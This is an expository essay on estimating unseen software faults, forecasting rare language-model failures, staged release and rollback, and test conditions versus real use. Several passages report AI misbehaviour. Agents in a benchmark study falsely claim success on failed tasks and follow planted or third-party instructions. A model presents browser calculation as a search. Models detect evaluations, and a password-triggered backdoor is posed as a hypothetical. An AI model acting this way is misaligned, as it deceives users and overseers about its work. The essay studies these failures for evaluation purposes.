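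Böhme also estimated how many paths the fuzzer could ever reach. The formula adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of paths found so far, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice, which gives a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours the same formula gave about 5,200. That second estimate was too low, because the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. Statisticians designed the formula as a lower limit, so a low estimate is less of a failure than a high one. Still, a tester who stopped after a day would have believed that the fuzzer had found 98% of the paths it could reach.

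The main experiment covered six open-source programs, with ten runs of 100 hours on each. Nobody knew the true number of paths, so Böhme compared earlier estimates with the estimate at 100 hours. For four programs, the estimated total came within 10% of the 100-hour value in the first 12 hours, and for the other two it took 48 hours. This shows that the estimates stabilize, but not that they are accurate.

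Böhme let the runs on one program, libxml2, continue for 800 hours, which allows a partial check of the method. After 48 hours, the average run had found 6,672 paths, an estimated 67% of the total. That implies about 9,900 paths, but the average run eventually found 10,846. In the libjpeg-turbo runs, the number of paths seemed to level off and then suddenly jumped, in one case after about 65 hours. Such jumps can happen when the fuzzer produces a "magic number", a particular value that a file must contain before the program will process the rest of it. Böhme compares this to surveying the world's rainforests but leaving out Madagascar, which would give no hint of the many species that live only there.

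### Fuzzers that change as they run

Good–Turing estimation assumes that the probabilities stay the same, but AFL changes them. AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and alters it to make more inputs, so similar behaviour becomes easier to reach. Böhme recognised this in 2018 and argued that the distortion would fade as discoveries became rarer.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) later reported in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that this distortion makes the usual estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk with adaptive fuzzers. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have needed to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer. They proposed two kinds of replacement. One counts only the one-off discoveries made since the fuzzer last added to its collection of inputs. The other makes a separate estimate for each input in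 the collection and averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer chooses each input.

For fuzzers that don't adapt, the error goes the other way, according to *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025). Testers often count blocks of code instead of paths, and a single run can reach many new blocks at once. In the paper's illustration, the 100th run enters a part of the program that no earlier run had reached, and the number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.2, which is too large to be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain a block no other run reached. Only three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%.

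They compared the two estimates on eight programs by running the fuzzer for longer and recording how often it found new code. The new estimate's typical error was about a fifth as large as the old one's. For the database SQLite, the true probability of finding new code fell to one in 10,000 after about 5.5 hours. The new estimate reached that level about 20 minutes later, while the old one had not reached it after 24 hours.

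Both estimates were far too high as measures of the risk of finding a bug, because most new code doesn't contain one. In four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find, the new estimate was too high by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, and the old one by a factor of roughly 120 to 3,600.

Researchers are also still looking for ways to tell when to trust an estimate of the total reachable code. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, examine a proposal that adaptive fuzzing distorts the estimate least when the number of elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. They note that this has been hard to test because the true total isn't known.

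### From fuzzers to users

A fuzzer's inputs reveal little about what ordinary users will experience. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, therefore apply the same formula to people trying a program before its release. They divide the number of defects that testers encountered exactly once by the total number of encounters with defects. They describe the result as a conservative upper bound on the probability that a user will encounter a defect that testers did not.

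They tested the claim on simulated programs, where they knew the truth. In one simulation there were 20 bugs, and each encounter was equally likely to involve any of them:

| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate was at least as high as the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

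The estimate is too high on average, as the two sums in the derivation imply. But a developer has only one sample, and with 25 encounters the supposed upper bound was below the true value 47% of the time. A 95% upper limit would be below it at most 5% of the time.

The improvement at 100 encounters is also misleading. In about 89% of those samples, testers had already found all 20 bugs, so the true value was zero and no estimate could be too low. In the other 11%, at least one bug remained, so the true value was at least 5%. The estimate could reach 5% only if at least five bugs turned up exactly once, but the average number that did was 0.6. The bound therefore failed in almost every sample with a bug left to find.

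The estimate is zero when no defect has been seen exactly once. If testers have met two bugs 25 times each and no others, the formula gives a zero chance of meeting a new bug, which 50 encounters can't establish. Lee and Böhme avoid this in their experiments by replacing a zero count of once-seen defects with one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and mention that a developer could add a margin for sampling error, but their bound doesn't include one.

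The calculation also leaves out uses in which nothing goes wrong. In the simulation, the probabilities of the 20 bugs add up to 100%, so every user meets a bug. With real data, as in the example with 40 crash reports, the formula gives the chance that the next defect a user meets is new. To get the chance per session, the developer has to multiply the 12.5% by the 4% of sessions that crash, which gives 0.5% again. Skipping this step makes the program look worse than it is, at least when users rarely meet a defect. But if a typical user meets ten defects, each with a 12.5% chance of being new, the chance of meeting at least one new defect is about 74%, far higher than 12.5%.

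They also argue that the estimate automatically covers bugs hidden behind other bugs. If a crash prevents anyone from reaching part of a program, nobody can report the faults there, but they argue that no more users could reach those faults than reach the crash. That holds for the program as it stands, but developers usually fix the bugs they find. Suppose 30 of 100 testers hit the same crash at an online checkout, and the testers find nothing else. The estimate is zero because the crash occurred more than once. After the developers fix it, those 30 testers reach the payment page for the first time, and if that page is broken too, 30% of users will meet a new bug. A repaired program needs a new estimate from new data, as Littlewood argued about reliability growth models.

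Even if a program doesn't change, predicting its unseen bugs from the seen ones requires data that record every encounter with a bug. People often don't report a bug that someone else has already reported, so most bugs in a public bug tracker appear only once, however many users they affect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore recommend automatic crash reports.

### Forecasting a model's rarest answers

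With AI models, a tester can learn more from each prompt than whether it passes or fails. A single test will almost certainly not distinguish a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries from one that never does, but the tester can also estimate each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast failures in up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

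The researchers first measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific sentence, they can calculate this directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. Otherwise they sample many answers to the query and count how many show the behaviour.

They then convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and rank the queries. Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. Under one common pattern, called the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given high score falls in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the rarer queries that a larger sample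 would contain.

For example, suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth worst has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Moving from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the line continues, every further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by a third again:

| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the worst query |
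|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Sampling one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly reveal no failures, but the forecast shows that the model could be unsafe in wider use.

The main experiments concerned requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with what the larger sets showed. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the typical size of the errors, as the factor by which the forecast was too high or too low:

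| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | about 50 | about 240 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | about 6 | about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer in all | about 20 | about 330 |

The method clearly beats the baseline, but its average error, a factor of 50, is still large. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

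Most of these tests used the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each query and checked them for a relevant keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would produce the keyword more than half the time.

They also tested whether the method could help a tester with a fixed budget choose between generating many attacks with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one. The goal was to produce the most effective attack. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time. Always choosing the option that was better more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

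In all these experiments, the test queries and later queries came from the same source, but real attackers change their methods when one fails, and users find new uses for a model. The tester also has to choose beforehand which behaviour to measure, so the method can't reveal a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy if nobody is measuring it.

Jones and colleagues built on narrower work by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton. In *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2024), Wu and Hilton estimated how often one specific token would be a model's most likely output across artificially generated prompts. Researchers have since applied extreme value theory to ordinary software too. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) covers fuzzers that compare how a program behaves on similar inputs. It estimates how likely a longer run is to find a bigger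 difference than any found so far. For a login page that takes longer to reject some guesses than others, that would mean estimating the risk of a larger and more revealing delay.

### What each method assumes about the tail

Statisticians call the rarest events in a distribution its tail. A run of n tests provides very little direct evidence about events much rarer than one in n, so any precise claim about them depends on an assumption about the tail.

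The derivation of Good–Turing estimation works for any set of probabilities, but it guarantees only that the estimate is about right on average. Suppose one program has no faults left, and another has one undiscovered fault that causes a failure once in 10,000 uses. About 90% of the time, the second program will run 1,000 times without failing from that fault, so its record will look just like the first program's and the estimate will be the same for both. An error of one in 10,000 is tiny, but with a million uses a day it means 100 failures a day. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas cite a 2019 proof by Elchanan Mossel and Mesrob Ohannessian that nobody can consistently estimate the missing mass without assumptions about the tail.

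Böhme explicitly makes such an assumption in his main hypothesis, which is that the rare species already found hold almost all the available information about those still undiscovered. This is reasonable if the probabilities decline gradually, so that species seen once are only slightly more common than those not yet seen. It fails if the unseen species are much rarer, as with code that runs only when a file contains the right magic number. His estimate of the total number of paths also assumes that the rarest paths are about equally rare. If they aren't, the estimate is only a lower limit. The simplest form of capture–recapture assumes that the faults everyone missed are no harder to find than the others.

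Jones and colleagues assume that the line through the ten worst test queries continues beyond them. That could hold if the worse queries outside the test are only stronger versions of those in it. But suppose someone has secretly trained a model to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contains a certain password. If no test query contains the password, it doesn't affect the ten highest scores, so the forecast could be accurate for every other kind of query and still miss those that contain it.

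## The view that software must also be watched in use

A fault that depends on a rare date, an odd file or a secret password may stay hidden until a real user supplies it. Many engineers who run large online services conclude that no check before release is enough. According to Hilton's *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017), Google's reliability engineers had seen so many outages follow a new version that they assumed every release might contain a bug. These engineers still test, but they also give each change to a few people first, measure what happens, and keep the old version ready, so that a fault the tests missed harms fewer people for less time.

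### Staged release

In a staged release, engineers install the new version on a small part of the service, called the canary, and keep the old version on the rest, called the control. After a set time, they compare the two. If the canary is doing no worse, they widen the release, perhaps from 1% of users to 10% and then to everyone. Otherwise, they put the old version back.

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If engineers release it to everyone at once, one request in five fails until they fix it. If they send it only 5% of the traffic, the error rate of the whole service rises by one percentage point. An increase that small may look like ordinary noise, so engineers have to count errors separately for each version.

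The control needs to run at the same time as the canary. A team that releases on a Monday and compares the results with those from the day before is comparing a working day with a weekend. The time of day also matters, because performance faults tend to appear only under heavy load and a canary run at three in the morning may miss them.

The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). By that estimate, the other three quarters need some other remedy.

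### Telemetry and automatic rollback

Telemetry is the measurements that a running system sends back to its operators, such as error counts, response times and memory use. At Meta, every change to code or settings has to pass automatic health checks based on telemetry as it rolls out. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes each check as having a measurement to fetch, a threshold, and a list of the release stages at which the check makes sense. The threshold can be fixed, such as an error rate below 1%, or a comparison with machines that still run the old version. A comparison works better on busy evenings, when errors rise in both groups.

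If a check fails, most of Meta's release systems restore the previous version without waiting for a person, and others pause and call an engineer. In either case the owner of the service gets a message with the failed check and the measurement behind it.

False alarms are the main ongoing problem. Each one stops a release, and engineers who see too many start ignoring them. Meta started labelling alarms as true or false and let engineers test a new threshold on 30 days of past data before using it. Over a year, the false-positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7%. KL and colleagues stress that a check can also become so loose that it catches nothing, but they give no comparable figure for bad changes the checks missed.

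Rollback protects only against the kinds of change it covers. The internet company Cloudflare released software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing shares of customers, and could reverse a release automatically. But it sent settings changes to its whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that two such changes caused global failures. On November 18, 2025, the network had serious trouble delivering traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. On December 5, it failed for 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes.

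The December failure began when engineers used a killswitch, a control for quickly turning off part of a system. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) concludes that every reliability feature adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail. By May 2026, Cloudflare had extended gradual, monitored release to most internal settings changes.

### How rare a fault the first users can reveal

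The probability that a fault of rate p appears at least once in n independent early uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound. In 30,000 such uses, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses has a 95% chance of appearing, while one that occurs once in a million has only a 3% chance.

Suppose a service handles three million uses a day, and its engineers spend a day at each stage:

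| Share of users with the new version | Uses in a day | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-a-million fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30,000 | 95% | 3% |
| 10% | 300,000 | almost 100% | 26% |
| 100% | 3,000,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The more common fault would cause about three failures on the first day, compared with 300 if everyone had received the new version at once. The rarer fault will probably not appear until everyone has the new version, so engineers have to keep watching after the last stage.

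These figures also hold only if someone recognises each failure and knows that the new version caused it. That is realistic for a new kind of crash but not for a small rise in a common error. If the old version fails once in 1,000 uses, 30,000 uses of the new version will produce about 30 ordinary errors, give or take five or six, and the new fault will add three. To have a 95% chance of noticing the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the engineers would need about 1.1 million uses of the new version, even if they knew the old error rate exactly.

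### Replaying recorded traffic

Engineers can get some of the benefit of real use without exposing anyone to the new version, by recording requests and sending them to it again. Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, describe how Meta does this for the systems that recommend posts and videos:

1. A few servers record a random sample of incoming requests, between one in 100,000 and one in 14,800.
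2. When a programmer proposes a change, the platform starts the old and new versions on matched machines.
3. It sends the same recorded requests, usually from the last one to four hours, to both versions.
4. It compares their errors, speed and use of resources. No user receives the replies.

Both versions get identical requests, so an unusually heavy request can't make the new version look worse by chance. But replay preserves only the content of requests, not how many arrived at once or how a user's next request would have depended on the last reply.

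Replay can also do damage when the version under test calls other services that real users depend on. At Meta, one proposed change sent wrongly shaped data to a shared prediction service and left some of its machines unable to work until someone restarted them. Meta now sends many of these calls to separate copies of the shared services. Over 90 days, programs on those copies crashed or stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times, many of them repeats of the same crash, without directly affecting the machines that serve users.

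OpenAI replays past conversations by removing the old model's last answer and having a new model write another. It tested the resulting forecasts for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. In hindsight, the method would also have revealed "calculator hacking", in which a model used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. This was the only new kind of misalignment OpenAI found in the traffic it studied. These are good results for fairly common behaviour, though people may use a more capable model differently from the one in the recorded conversations.

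Replay is much harder for an agent, because each action changes what the agent sees next. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, gave a new model the recorded inputs from 99 runs of an older one. The older model reproduced every run, but the new model departed from the record in all 99. After the first different action, the record can't show what would have followed.

They propose saving the state of the agent's test environment during the original runs, then restarting from the point where the behaviour would change. They tried this with a rule that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try again. From the records alone, they could say only that between 24.4% and 34.5% of runs would break the safety policy. Restarting from the saved states gave an estimate of 27.9%, and live runs gave 28.8%. But they did this in a sandbox they could copy and restore, which isn't possible with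 a customer's bank account.

### Six changes that made Claude worse

The US standards institute NIST (2026) found many gaps in how developers monitor AI systems after release. Two accounts by Anthropic show how hard such monitoring can be, even for a company with many checks. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (spring 2026) covers three changes to the company's coding agent and related products.

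| Change | Introduced | First fixed or withdrawn | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Faulty selection of the next word | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another | 9–10 and 17–18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
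| Agent repeatedly lost its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
| Strict limits on the length of replies | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

Anthropic doesn't give the day on which it recognised each problem, so the last column is an upper limit on the time to detection.

In the 2025 case, Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a release to a small canary group. All three bugs got through, though Anthropic lists these checks for its process as a whole and not for each bug.

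The first bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests, so a canary of 30,000 would have included about 240 affected requests. The servers still returned answers, though worse ones, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the evaluations didn't detect the decline. On August 29, a routine change to the way servers shared their work sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. A canary for the original change couldn't have shown this increase, because the routine change came three weeks later.

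The second bug was a wrong setting that could put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer. The third was in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones. An earlier workaround had hidden that bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

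Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Once engineers identified the stray-character bug, they could fix it by withdrawing the change that caused it.

The 2026 changes had passed different checks. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to shorten long waits, after its evaluations showed slightly worse results but much faster replies on most tasks. The evaluations had measured the loss in quality, but the company misjudged how much users would mind it.

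The lost reasoning was an ordinary bug. The software should have cleared old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept clearing it on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, tests of single components and of the whole product, automated verification, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company. It took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

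Under the length limits, the agent was to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final reply. Weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

In both cases, problems that the checks had missed appeared in use, and Anthropic credits its users with helping to find the causes. That supports watching software in use, but it doesn't show that no earlier check could have worked. A wider set of evaluations would have caught the length limits. Anthropic's newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, found the bug behind the lost reasoning when it was later given the faulty code and all the relevant surrounding code. However, it is easier to choose the right check after a failure. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems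 that serve users, and to be more gradual in releasing changes that might make Claude less capable.

### When rollback comes too late

Staged release reduces harm partly by exposing a chosen group of users to faults first. Cloudflare, for example, sends some updates to non-paying customers first. This may be reasonable when a fault would only cause a brief website outage, especially if the company tells those customers, but it is harder to defend when a fault could injure someone.

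Rollback restores the program but does not always undo its effects. Engineers can restore a web page in minutes, and a shop can refund a wrong charge, but nobody can recall private data that strangers have copied. In Google's worked example of a canary release, exposing only 5% of traffic to the new version causes a twentieth as many errors as a full release would. Google notes that this calculation covers availability, not incidents such as data leaks. A single faulty request might expose the entire customer database.

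Some failures trigger no warning. If the faulty `mean` returns 2 instead of 2.5, the server still records a successful request. GPT-4o's flattery could even improve the figures that OpenAI was watching. Someone has to look for such failures deliberately, for instance by auditing randomly chosen code changes.

Other effects take longer to appear than the observation period allows. KL and colleagues describe faults that become visible only after hours of traffic, while other releases wait in the queue. Suppose a new version slowly uses up memory and crashes after ten days. If the team releases every day, each release restarts the software, so the team may first see the crash over a holiday, when releases stop. Harm to people can take even longer to appear, as when a user gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot.

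### What real use can supply

A strong argument for watching software in use, rather than relying on better tests, is that testers usually have to guess the operational profile on which the zero-failure bound depends. Real use supplies that profile directly, including combinations of events that nobody thought to test, and continues to supply it as people's habits change.

Use during the early release can still differ from later use. Cloudflare's employees and non-paying customers may use its network differently from a large bank, and an attacker may wait until everyone has the new version. Engineers can reduce the difference between early and later users by choosing the canary group at random from all users, but then customers with more to lose also share the early risk.

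The reply is adequate for a service that handles many separate requests, where failures show up quickly in the measurements, each failure does little harm, and engineers can restore the old version within minutes. Most web pages, search results and video recommendations fit that description. The reply is also adequate for crashes and garbled text in a chatbot, but much less so for subtle changes in the quality of its advice.

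Watching software in use is inadequate for a reactor's protection system, which may face one real demand a year, so collecting 30,000 uses would take 30,000 years. It is also inadequate for an AI agent that can delete records or send money, unless something outside the agent limits or delays those actions. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, so any check that might stop the release has to come before it.

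## Do the tested conditions match those of use?

All five views depend on whether test results from one set of conditions hold under another. Statistics can describe the population that the tests came from, but showing that real use resembles that population requires other evidence.

### A group that the tests never reach

Suppose a chain of shops uses `mean` to work out the average order at each branch on each day. In 1% of cases the branch takes no orders, so the list of orders is empty and the function crashes. The tester draws 3,000 lists at random from the chain's order files. But the till system creates a file only when a branch takes an order, so none of the lists is empty and every test passes.

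The zero-failure bound puts the failure rate below 0.1%, which is correct for days with orders. In real use, however, the function fails 1% of the time, so a million calls will produce about 10,000 crashes.

In general, if a share w of real use falls in a group that the tests never reach, then

failure rate in use = (1 − w)a + wb

where a is the failure rate in the tested part and b is the rate in the untested group. The 3,000 clean tests limit a to 0.1%, but they leave b free to be anything up to 100%. With w at 1%, the total could be as high as 1.1%. A million clean tests from the same files would lower that only to 1.0003%.

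Sampling from real use would have taken little effort. Of 3,000 calls recorded from the running software, about 30 would have been empty lists, and even 299 calls would have had a 95% chance of including one. A tester who knows about the group can also test it separately. For a group whose failures are less predictable, 299 clean tests inside it would put an upper limit of 1% on b, and of 0.01% on the group's contribution to the total. The tester did not know that some days have no file, and more computing time could not have revealed this.

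Testing groups in the wrong proportions can mislead in the same way as leaving a group out. Suppose a group makes up 1% of use but only three of the 3,000 tests, and the software fails on half of the inputs in that group and on no others. There is a one-in-eight chance that all three tests pass, and the tester will then report an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, when the software fails 0.5% of the time in use.

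### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a data file to Windows computers running its Falcon software, and those that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a condition that no test had included.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the program and, between releases, sends out data files with patterns for it to look for. A component called the Content Interpreter compares these patterns with activity on the computer.

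In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new kind of pattern for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the code that called the interpreter supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the interpreter then did not read the value.

The automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases, which CrowdStrike had chosen to represent the expected range of use. The hand-selected data for every case had a wildcard in the 21st field, so repeating the tests would not have tried a specific value there. The pattern also passed a stress test, again with a wildcard in that field. Microsoft's certification programme includes fuzzing and injected faults, but it used the data files that were current at the time of certification, so it could not cover a file that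 CrowdStrike wrote months later.

CrowdStrike had already sent out several files with the new kind of pattern, and all of them had worked, but they were no better as evidence because they too had wildcards in the 21st field. On July 19, one new pattern required a specific value there. A separate checking program approved the file because it was written on the assumption that the interpreter would receive 21 values. When the interpreter tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon to be back online.

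In this case the untested condition did not occur in real use until CrowdStrike itself created it, so a sample of real use from June would have missed it too. CrowdStrike created it by writing a file that used the software in a permitted way that nobody had tried.

Counting the fields tested with a specific value would have shown the gap, since 20 of the 21 could have had such a test and the last could not have passed one. CrowdStrike now requires such a test for every field, along with scenarios closer to production use. It also added a build-time check that the number of values matches the definition, which rules out this mistake for every file, including untested ones. It now releases data files in stages as well. The crash came so quickly and reliably that releasing the file to even a small group of machines first would have revealed it.

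### The same question asked again

AI evaluations often ask each question once, in one wording. Users ask the same thing repeatedly and in their own words, so a good score may not reflect the answers they will get. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much this difference matters for questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

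The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three close variants, which need the same skill but change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The researchers, all from Google, collected six answers to each prompt from each of 18 models. From these they calculated the chance that a single answer is right, and the chance that all 16 answers are right when a model answers each of a family's four prompts four times.

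The second measure is much stricter. If one of the six answers to a prompt is wrong, the single-try score for that prompt is 83%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers leave out the wrong one, so the chance that all four are right is 33%. The family's score can't be higher than 33%, even if the other three prompts are perfect.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. These models gave at least one right answer for every family, so they had the necessary ability but did not always use it. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less on pictures than on text.

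The 86% is higher than the single-try scores would suggest. If every answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right for only about 61% of families. The errors must therefore cluster in a few families that a model often gets wrong, while it always gets many others right. A user with a task from one of those few families would see errors regularly, even if the developer's tests happened to come from the reliable families and showed almost none.

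Models would probably score higher on ordinary requests than these figures suggest, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several earlier models had got it wrong at least once, and they chose variants in a similar way. Individual human raters also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions correctly even after the researchers had dropped the ones people found hardest. Nobody measured how consistent people are over 16 answers.

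### The same task in different surroundings

For an agent, the conditions of use include everything it may come across while it works. Most agent benchmarks put the agent in a simulated world that contains little besides what the task needs. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) kept the tasks the same and changed the surroundings.

They started from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine apps for things like email, messages and payments, and used 618 of its tasks. They ran each task in its original world and then again with up to four hazards, first one at a time and then all together:

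- A person who did not set the task asks for a change to it. For example, the user wants a particular new password, and an acquaintance emails to say that another one would be better.
- A record that the agent reads contains text telling it to do something unrelated to the task.
- Something the agent reads asks it to make a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- An action returns an error that doesn't reveal if it took effect, so repeating it blindly might, say, send a payment twice.

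The user's goal, the correct final state and the program that judged success stayed the same throughout. Any difference in the pass rate therefore comes from the surroundings. The study covered 3,678 versions of the tasks, 16 models and about 202,000 runs.

The average pass rate fell from 69.5% in the original worlds to 31.3% with all the hazards present. The table shows some of the models. Its last two columns give the share of failed runs in which the agent's final message claimed success.

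| Model | Passed, original world | Passed, all hazards | False success, original world | False success, all hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 56.0% | 62% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 72.5% | 67% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 27.5% | 51% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48.0% | 18.9% | 98% | 96% |
| Mean of all 16 | 69.5% | 31.3% | 81% | 88% |

GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth in the original worlds and first with the hazards, while Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from joint third to eighth. A buyer who chose between these two by their scores in the original worlds would have picked the worse one for an environment with hazards.

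GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the original tasks on a single try, but only 44% of the hazardous versions even with four tries at each.

The five best models lost 46.7 percentage points and the five weakest lost 24.5, so the strongest models fell furthest in absolute terms, as Lia and Dipta stress. But the weakest models started from much lower scores and lost a slightly larger share of them (56%, against 50% for the best).

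The request from another person caused the most failures. When it was the only problem added, the models failed 42% of the tasks they had previously passed, compared with 22% for the ambiguous error, 19% for the app outside the task and 10% for the planted text. Agents that read the request followed it 46% of the time. Evaluations of agents have concentrated on planted text, which caused the fewest failures in this study.

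Agents also made false or exaggerated claims of success more often, in 61.4% of all runs, up from 27.4%. Most of that rise came from agents failing more often. If they had kept claiming success in 81% of failed runs, as they did originally, such claims would still have risen from about 25% of all runs to 56%. But the six models that made the fewest false claims in the original worlds showed the six largest increases, so a low rate in a clean test did not carry over either.

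None of this shows that agents fail 69% of the time in real use. The researchers designed the hazards, and for most tasks they added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's messages, which made the agent more likely to encounter the hazards. Small design choices also affected the results. The models lost 3.6% of their passes when the planted text was in an email and 24.3% when it was in a text message. The researchers describe an agent's ordinary score as a ceiling on its real-world performance. That seems likely for these tasks, although a real user can sometimes help by answering a question.

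A developer would need to know how often the hazards occur in real tasks to make a forecast from the two pass rates. If all four were present in one task out of ten and absent from the rest, the average pass rate would be about 66%. If they were present in half of all tasks, it would be about 50%. The study was not designed to measure that share.

### When the model suspects a test

A function like `mean` gives a tester and a customer the same answer, but a language model may not, because it can sometimes detect that it is being evaluated. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model acts differently when it detects signs of a test, even tests that copy real requests in exactly the right proportions could miss nearly all of real use, compared with the 1% missed in the example of the shops.

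When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026).

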